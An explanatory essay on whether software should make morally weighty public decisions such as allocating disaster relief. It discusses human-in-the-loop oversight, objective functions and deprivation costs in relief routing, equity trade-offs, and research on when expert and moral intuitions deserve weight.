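# Should machines be trusted with morally weighty public decisions when human intuition disagrees?

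## What does it mean for a machine to decide against human intuition?

Public bodies use software to forecast floods, rank patients, check welfare claims and plan deliveries of aid. Much of this work is clerical, but some of it determines who gets help and who waits. In those cases, the software's answer sometimes seems plainly wrong to the officials in charge or the people it affects.

Suppose a relief coordinator has one truck of drinking water after a flood, and it has to leave within minutes. A village in the hills has waited longest, and its people have been phoning her since morning. Her planning system ranks a larger town on the plain first. She feels strongly that the village should come first, but she can't quite say why. People may die in whichever place she passes over, and she will have set aside either her conscience or a calculation that may have been right.

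She is making a morally weighty public decision, meaning a choice made in the public's name that distributes serious harm or benefit among people. A householder who decides which of her own rooms to sandbag first makes a private choice, and she answers for it mostly to her family. A driver who picks between two equally fast roads makes a purely technical choice, since the same people get the same water at the same time. But a technical choice can become a morally weighty one. If one road is slower and a dialysis patient lives at the end of it, the choice of road distributes harm, even if the person who configured the route planner thought only about fuel.

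### From data to action

Getting from river gauge readings to a truck on the road takes four steps. Prediction turns data into estimates of what will happen under each option, such as how high the water will rise, how many households will have nothing to drink, and whether the hill road will hold. Valuation assigns a worth to those outcomes so that a program can compare them, including how much worse, if at all, a third day without water is than a first. Recommendation combines these estimates and values into a ranking or a single choice. Execution carries the choice out.

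In its simplest form the combining step is an expected value. For each option *a*, the program multiplies the probability of each possible outcome *o* by the value of that outcome, and adds up the results:

S(a) = Σ p(o | a, E) × v(o)

E is the evidence the system has, p is the probability of an outcome given that evidence, and v is the value of that outcome. The system recommends the option with the highest S.

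Human judgement can enter at every step. A forecaster can correct a prediction. Valuation always involves human judgement, because v does not come from the data. An agency or an engineer chose it, or chose a proxy for it, perhaps without noticing. The coordinator can override the machine's recommendation by replacing it with a different decision, and the people who carry out a decision can rescue or spoil it. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (2026) describes a case from Montecito, California, where heavy rain followed the 2017 Thomas Fire. Santa Barbara County told everyone in the "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave, when most of them should have left at once. The mudslide killed 23 people. The failure lay in the wording of a message, and no machine had a part in it.

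### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and defence planners describe the human's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine only recommends an action, and nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine's output takes effect by default, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the output takes effect even if the person on the spot objects, so the machine's decision is binding.

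The labels describe how a system is designed, and practice can differ. A supervisor who has four seconds to veto and forty screens to watch is effectively out of the loop, even if the design places them on it. A coordinator who approves every plan unread, through what psychologists call automation bias (a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), is in the loop only in the sense that she presses the button.

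Policy documents also use "human in the loop" more loosely than engineers do. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 American organisations, most of them close to disaster work. Under their "Human-in-the-Loop" principle, AI augments human judgement and officials "retain accountability for decisions based on AI outputs". This does not by itself require a person to approve each output first, although elsewhere they recommend human validation before anyone acts. One official told them about dispatch software that her city is building to automate "human-approved notifications". A person who approves each notification as it goes out is in the loop, but someone who only approved the wording six months earlier is at best on the loop, because the software is sending the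 alerts.

Officials are also interested in the far end of the scale, at least as a research subject. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called In the Moment, which began with battlefield triage. Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* quotes the programme's announcement, which placed the work in the context of "human off-the-loop decision-making in difficult domains".

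### Three sources of conflict

When the coordinator and her planning system disagree, the formula has three places where they can come apart: p, E and v.

They may make different predictions from the same evidence. Both have the river gauge readings, but the system estimates that the hill road will stay open until tomorrow, and she expects it to flood tonight.

The human decision-maker or the machine may have information that the other lacks. A driver may have just radioed her that the village well is contaminated, and nobody has entered that into the system. Facts that she has and the machine lacks are her private information. The system may also hold satellite images of a district that she has never seen. Grist describes an everyday example of missing information. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, had a model from the start-up EM1 rewrite a flood alert from a New Mexico county.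 The new text was much clearer than the original, but somebody at the county would have had to fill in the location of the flooding, the area to evacuate and the place to look for updates, which the model had left blank.

Or the machine and the coordinator may value outcomes differently. The coordinator accepts every number on the screen, including the one that shows the truck helping more people in the town, but still believes that those who have waited longest should be helped first. DARPA designed In the Moment around roughly this kind of dispute. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) lists disaster relief among the operations where there is often no single right answer, and defines difficult decisions partly as those where "trusted decision-makers disagree". The definition also mentions uncertainty and time pressure, so people who disagree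 about values in these cases will often disagree about facts too.

Knowing that a person and a machine disagree is not enough to tell why. Suppose an agency is deciding whether to order an evacuation before a possible flood (the numbers here are invented). Evacuating causes harm C whether or not the flood comes: disruption, road accidents, and residents who will be slower to leave next time (Sutton calls this "warning fatigue"). Staying put causes harm L if the flood comes. If evacuating would prevent all of L, it is the better choice whenever p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of a flood. That means evacuating when p is above C/L. If the agency has set L at ten times C, the threshold is 10 percent. The system estimates the probability at 5 percent, so it recommends waiting, but the official on duty wants to evacuate.

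She may have looked at the same gauges as the system and put the chance of a flood at 20 percent. She may have taken a call about a leaking embankment, and the system might also return 20 percent if someone entered that news. Or she may accept the system's 5 percent but think that a flood without an evacuation is fifty times as bad as a needless evacuation, which lowers the threshold for evacuating to 2 percent. A log of overrides will show the same entry in all three cases.

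Each kind of conflict needs a different remedy. A conflict over predictions calls for recording both forecasts and comparing their accuracy over enough floods. A conflict over information calls for pooling what each side has. The official enters what she knows about the embankment and runs the system again or, if there is no time, overrides it and records the fact she relied on. Neither remedy helps with a conflict over values, because both sides could have perfect foresight and still disagree. Somebody has to choose the weights, so the question becomes who has the legitimate authority to choose them for everyone else.

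It is easy to choose the wrong remedy for such a disagreement. If the coordinator objects to the system's weights, a vendor does not answer her by showing that its forecasts are excellent. If the agency lets each coordinator apply her own weights, it will treat two identical villages differently depending on who is on shift. If it forbids all overrides, coordinators can no longer act on information such as the radio message about the well.

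### Intuition and trust

The coordinator in the example can't quite say why the village should come first, which makes the sorting harder. The word "intuition" covers two things that feel much the same to the person who has them.

Expert intuition is a fast judgement of fact or action that rests on patterns learned from experience. A boat rescuer glances at brown water and senses that the river is about to rise before she can explain why. Moral intuition is a judgement, made without conscious reasoning, that an act is right or wrong, such as the sense that one doesn't abandon the people who called first. The rescuer's judgement can be checked by watching the river, but the moral judgement has no comparable test, and how much it is worth as evidence is a separate problem. A single hunch can contain both kinds of intuition. The coordinator's feeling about the village may come from an untutored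 sense of fairness, or from twenty years of watching hill villages run out of water faster than the census figures imply.

Expert intuition also needs practice, and disasters are rare in any one place. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, described to Grist an official who has sent one alert in their career, fifteen years ago, and now has a chemical plume approaching and the phone ringing. Dale thought AI would probably do a better job. Short staffing makes this worse. Greenberg and Anderson cite figures showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none. So the choice is often between a machine and a tired generalist, and the seasoned expert people tend to imagine in these arguments may not be available.

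The word "trust" is similarly used for two things, the willingness to depend on someone and whether that person deserves it. In its 2022 plan for In the Moment, DARPA planned to measure the willingness. Triage professionals would see decisions from a human, from an algorithm matched to human decision-making attributes and from an algorithm without that matching, not knowing which was which, and would choose the one they would delegate to. This is a sensible way to measure trust, but it is harder to establish whether the chosen decision-maker deserves it, especially when there is no agreed right answer to check against.

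People may trust a machine that is unreliable or distrust one that is reliable. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike. He wanted local people to take the risk seriously, and the graphic suited that purpose, but Laura Myers of the University of Alabama told Grist that it was meteorologically wrong. Members of the public may make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound warning because a machine wrote it. Ginny Katz, who advises disaster officials on technology, said that "AI-generated content does not feel authentic."

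### Where emergency management stands in 2026

Machines do not yet make many decisions about where to send emergency resources. The participants in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops named 40 promising uses for AI, and the ones they rated most valuable would help them understand what is happening, by predicting the effects of a disaster and condensing large volumes of incoming reports. Today they mostly use AI for more modest tasks, such as research, note-taking, translation and drafting plans with large language models (the technology behind chatbots). Allocation is further off, though one non-profit executive wanted predictive software to send resources to hotspots early in an emergency.

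AI products for emergency management are plentiful but not yet widely used. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND study of the American market, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies. Of these products, 53 percent were for disaster response and only 12 percent for preparedness. Most need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut. Companies claimed that their products met either of the two main standards for governing AI in fewer than 1 percent of cases, so buyers have little evidence that the products are trustworthy. The study cites 2025 surveys that found in-house AI in only 11 percent of local offices and 11 percent of state offices, while 79 percent of state agencies wanted AI that they were not yet using.

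Those figures probably understate how much staff use AI. Grist reports that most agencies bar employees from using generative AI, but the experts it interviewed were certain that many use it anyway, some through personal accounts. Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* says that the EU's chief scientific advisors called for an inventory of AI tools, particularly those already in use. Their request suggests that nobody had a full list.

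Official bodies mostly agree that people should make the decisions, with machines advising them. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), the overview of the initiative behind both American studies, presents AI as a way to improve decisions "while keeping humans in the loop". According to the Civil Protection Knowledge Network's summary of their statement, the chief scientific advisors stressed that the availability of AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making. Practitioners take a similar view. Dale would let a chatbot draft an alert but would keep control of sending it, and none of EM1's roughly one hundred client agencies and school districts uses its software to automate extreme-weather alerts.

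This position only partly answers the question, because it gives the coordinator the final decision but no guidance on how to make it. She still has to decide whether to follow the screen or her conscience, and if she always follows the same one, the formal arrangement hardly matters.

People fall roughly into three camps on whether a public body should delegate morally weighty decisions to a machine. Some hold that it never should, however good the machine's results, because a person must make such a choice and answer for it. Others hold that it should delegate whenever people end up better off, and that an official's discomfort is not a reason to let more people die. A third group holds that good results are not enough, and that a machine may decide only where the people affected have had a say in the rules, can find out the reasons for a decision, and can get a wrong one changed.

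## How does a relief-planning system choose who is helped first?

The coordinator's planning system put the town above the village because somebody had given it a formula for scoring plans, and the plan that served the town first scored better. Engineers call this formula the objective function, and an optimising system searches for the plan that makes its value as small or as large as possible. Researchers in humanitarian logistics, the study of how to move aid, have proposed many objective functions, and two sensible ones can rank the same two places in opposite orders.

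Official guidance doesn't settle which objective to use. For *Decision-making tools for distribution networks in disaster relief*, Smilowitz and Dolinskaya (2011) interviewed 32 people from 21 relief organisations and their partners, and compared their answers with published standards. Under the Sphere Handbook, which hundreds of aid groups helped to write, each person should get 2,100 calories a day, and agencies should give aid impartially and according to need. But neither the handbook nor the hurricane manuals of Florida and South Carolina have a procedure for when there isn't enough for everyone, so whoever writes the objective function ends up deciding how to handle a shortage.

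### From inputs to a plan

*A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) presents a model with a fairly typical structure. One depot serves a set of shelters after an earthquake but does not have enough stock to meet their needs.

The inputs, which the solver cannot change, are the number of people in need at each shelter, the stock, the number of trucks and what each can carry, and the travel time between every pair of places on the roads that remain open. The solver chooses the values of the decision variables. One set, xᵢⱼ, equals 1 if a truck drives directly from place i to place j and 0 if it doesn't. Another gives the amount each shelter receives.

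Constraints rule out plans that nobody could carry out or that the agency would not accept. Trucks can't carry more than their capacity, deliveries can't exceed the stock, no shelter gets more than it needs, one truck visits each shelter exactly once, and the deliveries must finish before a deadline. The objective function scores the remaining plans, and the solver searches for the one with the best score.

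One truck can visit 12 shelters in 479 million different orders, so the solver uses a method called branch-and-price to avoid checking every plan. It starts with a small set of good routes, finds the best combination of them, and then looks for a new route that would improve that combination. It repeats this until it can find no such route. A truck can't drive a fraction of a route, so if the answer includes fractions, the program splits the problem in two. In one half, a particular pair of shelters must come one after the other, and in the other half they may not. The program also keeps a bound on how good any plan could be. On 60 test cases built from the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey, the plans it found within two hours were on average within 0.007 percent of that bound.

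### Ways to score a plan

Let nᵢ be the number of people at site i, and hᵢ the hours they have gone without water by the time the truck arrives.

The oldest objective is to minimise cost, Σ tᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, where tᵢⱼ is the time or money it takes to drive from i to j. Anaya-Arenas, Ruiz and Renaud report in *Models for a Fair Humanitarian Relief Distribution* (2016) that half of the research on relief distribution minimises cost, while about a tenth of the work on distribution networks considers fairness. Minimising cost makes sense when there is enough for everyone, because the plans then differ mainly in cost, but in a shortage it gives no weight to who goes without.

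A planner can minimise total waiting, Σ nᵢhᵢ, where nᵢ people wait hᵢ hours. This counts every hour equally, whether it is a person's first or fiftieth. Or she can minimise the longest wait, max hᵢ, regardless of how many people are waiting. In 2008, Campbell, Vandenbussche and Hermann studied one such objective, minimising the latest arrival time. According to Smilowitz and Dolinskaya's summary, they found that aid arrives sooner than under a least-cost plan but transport costs more.

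Mostajabdaveh and colleagues measure inequity by comparing people in pairs. If cₐ is the share of person a's need that goes unmet, and N is the number of people, they minimise

μ + λΔ, where Δ = (1/N²) Σₐ Σ_b |cₐ − c_b|

Here μ is the average unmet share, and Δ is the average difference in that share between two people drawn at random. The Gini index equals Δ/(2μ). Minimising Δ alone would be a mistake, because Δ is also zero when nobody receives anything. The weight λ sets how much inequity matters. It is ½ here, and any value of ½ or below guarantees that making one person worse off while leaving everyone else the same can't improve a plan's score.

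Finally, social cost adds the cost of transport to the cost of suffering:

transport cost + Σ nᵢ γ(hᵢ)

The function γ gives the deprivation cost, a number assigned to the suffering of one person who goes without a vital good for h hours. It rises faster the longer the person waits.

### One truck and two places

In this invented example, the coordinator's truck can serve one site per trip. The town has 300 people, has been without water for 10 hours and is 2 hours away. The village has 60 people, has been without water for 40 hours and is 6 hours away.

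If the truck goes to the town first, the townspeople will have waited 12 hours when it arrives. It then drives 2 hours back to the depot and 6 hours to the village, where people will have waited 50 hours. If it goes to the village first, the villagers wait 46 hours and the townspeople 24. We can model the suffering caused by a wait of h hours as γ(h) = exp(kh) − 1, where k sets how steeply suffering rises with the wait.

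| Objective | Town first | Village first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total driving, including returns (hours) | 16 | 16 | tie |
| Total waiting (person-hours) | 6,600 | 9,960 | town first |
| Longest wait (hours) | 50 | 46 | village first |
| Average difference between two people's waits (hours) | 10.6 | 6.1 | village first |
| Average wait plus half that difference (hours) | 23.6 | 30.7 | town first |
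| Deprivation cost with k = 0.05 | 918 | 1,235 | town first |
| Deprivation cost with k = 0.1 | 9,541 | 8,916 | village first |

Small choices in defining an objective can also change who is helped first. Minimizing the longest wait sends the truck to the village first only if the wait starts when the water ran out. If it starts when the truck leaves, the longest wait is 10 hours with the town first and 14 with the village first, so the truck goes to the town first.

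The last two rows use the same flood, the same roads and the same people, and only k has changed. With k at 0.05, the cost of one more hour without water doubles about every 14 hours. With k at 0.1 it doubles about every 7 hours. The ranking flips at a k of roughly 0.092, which means doubling every seven and a half hours. As k shrinks towards zero, the ranking becomes the same as for total waiting, and as k grows very large, it becomes the same as for the longest wait. So this one parameter covers the whole range from adding up everyone's hours to looking only at whoever has waited longest, and setting it is a moral choice. (Whether the number of people should count at all is a dispute among philosophers.)

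A coordinator who rejects the town-first plan may therefore accept every distance and headcount in it and reject only k. If her screen shows only a ranking and two scores, she can't tell that k is what she objects to. She could challenge the plan more usefully if the system displayed the doubling time. Her judgment of the right doubling time would depend partly on how fast dehydration actually harms people and partly on how much priority a few people in desperate need should have over many in milder need.

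The planner's view of who should be helped first may differ from that of the people waiting for aid. *Equity in health and humanitarian logistics* points out that culture, social bonds and experiences shape the preferences by which communities judge how aid is distributed, and that aid they see as inequitable can lead to tension and even conflict.

### Putting a price on thirst

*On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models* (Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues, 2013) argues that relief planners should minimise social cost. Much of the case rests on the faults of the alternatives, which *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) describes. A model that minimises unmet demand treats two sites that each lack 100 rations as equally urgent, even if one has waited days longer.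 It also adds up unmet demand from day to day, although a person who has gone three days without food can't eat three days' rations when the truck comes.

Planners can require every site to receive some minimum amount. In a real shortage, that minimum may be impossible to meet, and planners then adjust it until the solver finds a plan, which makes the result arbitrary. Planners can also set a fixed penalty for each missed delivery, but if the penalty is low, the solver's plan will skip remote sites because delivering to them costs more than the penalty.

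A cost that rises the longer each person waits avoids most of this. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras also add a cost for people who are still waiting when the planning period ends. Without it, a site that never received a delivery would add nothing to the total, because their model otherwise counts suffering only when a delivery arrives.

Researchers estimate the curve from surveys. Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues (2016) made the first such estimate, for drinking water, in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*. They used contingent valuation, in which people state what they would pay for something that has no market price, and found that the cost does not rise in a straight line with time. Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues (2018) surveyed people in areas of Colombia hit by floods and earthquakes for *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian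 relief operations*. Respondents chose between hypothetical options, and the researchers inferred from those choices how much worse a longer wait for a basket of basic supplies would be. They too found that the cost rises faster the longer people wait.

*A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions* (Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues, 2020) uses a curve for water that has the same form as the one in the example. The curve comes from a 2018 paper by Moreno and others, with k equal to 0.1172 per hour and a cost of €31,752 for a person who goes 72 hours without water. With that k, the truck in the example goes to the village, so survey evidence would support the coordinator's feeling about the village.

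That evidence is shaky, however. Diehlmann and colleagues cite a review which found that curves for the same good can differ by a factor of three or more during a crisis, depending on the country and the method. They illustrate the effect with a plane that carries water for two cities. It can land in city A, which has 600 people, or city B, which has 200, and trucks take the rest of the water to the other city. Landing in A costs €1,114 in suffering and €560 in transport, while landing in B costs €1,377 and €280, so B is €17 cheaper overall. If the curve is three times as high, A is cheaper by about €500. Tripling the curve would change nothing in the one-truck example, where transport costs the same either way. In principle, an agency should run a new survey for each place and good, but few agencies will do so in the days after a disaster.

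The survey method also raises a moral objection, because what people say they would pay depends on how much money they have. A curve based on a poor district may therefore put a lower price on the same thirst. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras avoid this within a single operation by applying one curve to everybody, reasoning that relief groups rarely have detailed data on individuals. But then an infant and a healthy adult who have waited equally long count the same. Many agencies instead try to treat people differently according to need. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya describe agencies in Sudan and Niger that restricted food aid to the most malnourished children and their families.

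Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras also assume that the harm disappears once the water arrives. They acknowledge that deprivation can do permanent damage, but chose this case because it is easier to compute.

Adding the monetary value of suffering to logistics costs also hides a weighting between them. In a simulated failure of Berlin's water supply, Diehlmann and colleagues found deprivation costs of €455 million to €475 million, against logistics costs of at most about €1.1 million. The cost of transport and warehouses then has almost no influence on the plan. It still matters when lives are at stake, because money saved on warehouses could buy more supplies. Diehlmann and colleagues propose rescaling both costs to a common range and having the decision-maker set the weight between them openly.

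Planners could measure suffering without using money. Diehlmann and colleagues mention a scale from 0 to 10, and *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) lists other measures, such as the share of households whose outage has lasted longer than they can tolerate. These avoid putting a price on suffering, the most jarring feature of deprivation cost, but somebody still has to decide how a severe hardship for a few compares with a mild one for many. A coordinator who refuses to price suffering and sends the truck to the town has still acted as if k were below 0.092. The objections are strong reasons to distrust any particular curve and to show it to the people who use it, but weaker reasons to think that planners can do without one.

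### Efficiency, efficacy and equity

Even an accurate curve doesn't guarantee a fair plan. Gutjahr and Fischer (2018), in *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics*, proved that minimising total deprivation cost on a fixed budget can produce arbitrarily unfair results. The total can fall while one group's share of it grows, if enough other people gain. They added a term based on the Gini index and tested it on data from the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. The last reductions in average deprivation cost were too small to matter in practice but came with large increases in inequity, so a planner could make the plan far more equal by accepting a slightly higher average.

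In earlier work on relief networks by Anaya-Arenas and colleagues, models without an explicit fairness term could leave some distribution points with nothing while supplying others in full. Their partner, Fujitsu Consulting (Canada), rejected those plans, so the researchers wrote fairness into the objective. People's sense that the plans were wrong revealed that the formula was missing something. Changing the formula fixed the problem for every later plan, which overriding a single plan would not have done.

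Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik (2012), in *Models for relief routing*, distinguished three goals that relief planners often treat as one. Efficiency means low cost, efficacy means quick and sufficient aid, and equity means comparable service for all recipients. They used mathematical analysis and computer tests to examine how each goal changes the shape of the routes and the division of supplies. An agency that changes its goal may therefore have to redraw its routes as well as reorder its stops.

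Later models measured the trade-off. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues compared plans that minimise total unmet demand with plans that minimise inequity alone. The perfectly equal plans left 50 percent more demand unmet on average. When driving time was plentiful, plans that minimised a mixed measure of the two left no extra demand unmet and still cut the Gini index by about 34 percent. This was possible because many different plans deliver the same total, and a solver that minimises only total unmet demand may return any of them. They then tightened the cap on total driving time in one test case from Istanbul. The extra unmet demand under the mixed measure was zero at first, rose as high as 14.5 percent, and returned to zero under the tightest caps. The amount of extra unmet demand from a fairer plan therefore depends on the trucks and roads available.

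*Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics* (2021) reports a similar pattern over 100 random scenarios. A mild equity term improved equity by about 19 percent on average while the plans stayed quite effective. Stronger versions improved equity further but made the plans noticeably less effective.

Practitioners seem to favour equality more than many of the models do. Every allocation policy that interviewees described to Smilowitz and Dolinskaya aimed to meet an equal amount of need among the people it targeted. The researchers thought the right objective depends on the phase of the relief effort. In the first days, moving as much aid as possible as fast as possible may matter most, and equal shares suit the longer recovery better.

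### Wrong inputs

The 0.007 percent gap in the Van tests measures how close a plan is to the best one for the numbers entered, not whether those numbers are right.

In the one-truck example with k at 0.05, the town goes first by 918 to 1,235. If 150 uncounted people from nearby farms have taken shelter in the village, bringing the number there to 210, the village should narrowly go first, by 2,581 to 2,595. If instead the headcounts are right but a bridge is down, and the detour to the town takes 8 hours each way, the village should again go first, by 1,583 to 1,710. In both cases the screen still shows 918 against 1,235, and such a wide margin would probably reassure a planner.

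These errors are common in real operations. Relief groups often don't know which roads are passable, and Smilowitz and Dolinskaya note that a Red Cross truck may be unable to use a mapped road even in normal times. Stock figures are unreliable too. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya's interviewees described goods stuck in customs and partner organisations that failed to deliver on time. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras cite findings that about 60 percent of the material arriving in a disaster area should not have been sent.

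A wrong input could do serious harm because of one constraint in their model. The constraint forbids deliveries to any site that has gone without a vital good for longer than a person could survive, on the assumption that the people there have died. If the records show no water in the village for a week, but the villagers have been drinking from a spring, the model will exclude them from every plan. The coordinator, who has been on the phone with them since morning, knows they are alive. This private information should override the plan, whatever anyone thinks about k.

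### Planning for what nobody knows yet

Some recent models account for uncertainty. *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) uses a deprivation cost that reflects both fluctuating demand and how long people have waited. But most work on deprivation costs assumes fixed, known conditions, according to a review cited in *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (2023), a paper on planning deliveries by truck and drone.

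Planners who can't put probabilities on what might happen can prepare for bad cases instead. In a relief test in *Connecting Extreme-Point Generation and Decision Rules in Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), demand in each zone may fall anywhere between 40 and 160 percent of the estimate, and total demand between 75 and 125 percent. The planner supplies only the average and a limit on the typical deviation from it, and the model searches for the plan that performs best under the least favourable probabilities that fit those figures. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a contest for the same purpose. A "Red" player raises the cost of using particular links, a "Blue" planner solves the routing problem again, and they repeat the process.

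*CoRe-MARL* (2026) instead uses software agents that learn by trial and error how to move stock between relief centres without knowing in advance how conditions will change. In the simulated disasters, a more severe event raises demand and cuts supply, and outside relief arrives late.

These methods should make a plan less likely to fail when its estimates are wrong, but they also add a moral choice. If a cautious plan holds back water for a surge in demand, someone goes without it today, so an agency has to decide how much thirst it will accept now to guard against a shortage later. The methods also protect only against errors that planners anticipated. If the census wrongly lists a hamlet as empty, even the most cautious of these plans will send it nothing, because 40 to 160 percent of an estimated demand of zero is still zero.

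## How much weight does a human moral intuition deserve?

The coordinator's strong feeling that the village should come first may come from her experience of floods, from a sense of fairness, or from hearing frightened villagers on the phone while nobody in the town has a signal to call. She can't tell which from the feeling alone, so she needs another way to judge how much weight it deserves.

### When a fast judgement is a skilled one

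Psychologists have a fairly good account of when to trust the part of her hunch that concerns facts. Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuitions were often excellent. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed. On their account, skilled intuition is recognition, in which an expert matches something in the situation to a pattern in memory and so recalls the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough for cues to reliably predict what happens next, and if the expert has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

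Fire commanders often meet both conditions. Klein's team found that commanders rarely compare options. They think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead unless they spot a problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So the coordinator's inability to explain her hunch doesn't count heavily against it.

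People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. A coordinator can make a milder version of this mistake. If she sends the truck to the village and finds desperate people there, the visit seems to confirm her judgement, but she hasn't seen how people in the town are doing.

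Only some disaster command work meets the two conditions. An experienced boat rescuer has watched floodwater rise many times, and she soon learns whether she read it correctly. A dispatcher finds out the same day whether a truck got up a wet hill road. These judgements deserve real weight, even when a machine disagrees. But few officials ever order a city to evacuate, or divide one truckload of water between two places that need it, and those who do may do so once in a career. The feedback is also poor. If an official evacuates a district and no flood comes, she can't easily tell whether that was a bad judgement or a sensible precaution. If dirty water makes people ill, they may fall ill weeks later and go to a dozen clinics.

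Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Firefighters who know ordinary buildings may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves once its heat shielding is damaged. Experts can feel just as sure outside their competence as within it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain about each candidate. An agency should therefore ask the coordinator how many such floods she has handled and whether she found out what happened afterwards, because it learns little from how sure she is.

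In *Meat Versus Machines*, Gerras and Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, apply the same conditions to military command. Wars seldom offer a stable setting or clear feedback, and commanders who make bad decisions may not live to learn from them. Gerras and Hill conclude that the armed forces should treat the superiority of human intuition as a theory to test.

An expert's inability to judge a case well is not enough reason to defer to the machine. Kahneman and Klein note that a good algorithm needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change much. A once-in-a-century flood may offer none of these, in which case the machine's recommendation is also unreliable.

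These conditions help us judge the coordinator's sense that the village is about to run out of water, but not her sense that it *should* come first.

### The case for discounting moral intuition

People often hold on to a moral judgement after giving up every reason they offered for it. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Most people quickly said it was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, remembered that the story ruled out both, and still said it was wrong. The nurses couldn't give their reasons either, but a blood test could confirm their judgement.

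The best-known attack on moral intuition starts from two thought experiments. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, you can hit a switch that diverts it to another track, where it will kill one person, and most people say you should. In the second, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path, and most people say you shouldn't. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that explains why killing one person to save five is acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

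Joshua Greene and his colleagues looked for a psychological explanation instead. In 2001 they scanned the brains of people judging dilemmas like these. "Personal" cases such as the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. The minority who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Greene developed a dual-process theory from these findings. In this theory, quick emotional processes typically produce deontological judgements, which treat some acts as wrong even when they lead to a better outcome, while slower, controlled reasoning typically produces consequentialist judgements, which weigh acts by their results.

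Singer concludes from this that we should trust the reasoned answer, which is that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could only hurt each other at close range, so we evolved a strong aversion to shoving someone to their death. Switches are too recent for us to have evolved a similar aversion to killing with them. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. On this view, the coordinator feels drawn to the people whose voices she has heard because of an ancient response to nearby distress, and she should decide by the headcounts instead.

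Some of the scientific evidence has weakened since. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that a few unusual dilemmas accounted for the difference. Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) describes further problems. When two other researchers had five moral philosophers classify the dilemmas, a majority thought that only 5 of the 19 personal ones set a deontological option against a consequentialist one. The theory also predicts that a distracting task will make people slower to reach consequentialist answers and less likely to give them. When Greene's team gave people such a task in a later experiment, they were slower to reach those answers but no less likely to give them. Berker still thinks something like the two-process picture may be true.

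His main objection is that the brain evidence wouldn't matter even if it were sound. We can't dismiss a judgement merely because it is emotional, since emotions may be a way of noticing what matters. We also can't call it a crude shortcut to the moral truth unless we already know what the moral truth is. And if evolution discredits our reluctance to push the stranger, it should equally discredit our preference for saving five, since evolution shaped that too. The better argument is that deontological intuitions respond to how close and personal the harm is, which is morally irrelevant. But the claim that closeness is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition that no brain scan supports, so the argument would be just as strong without any mention of the brain. A deontologist can also make a parallel objection, that consequentialist judgement overlooks the separateness of persons.

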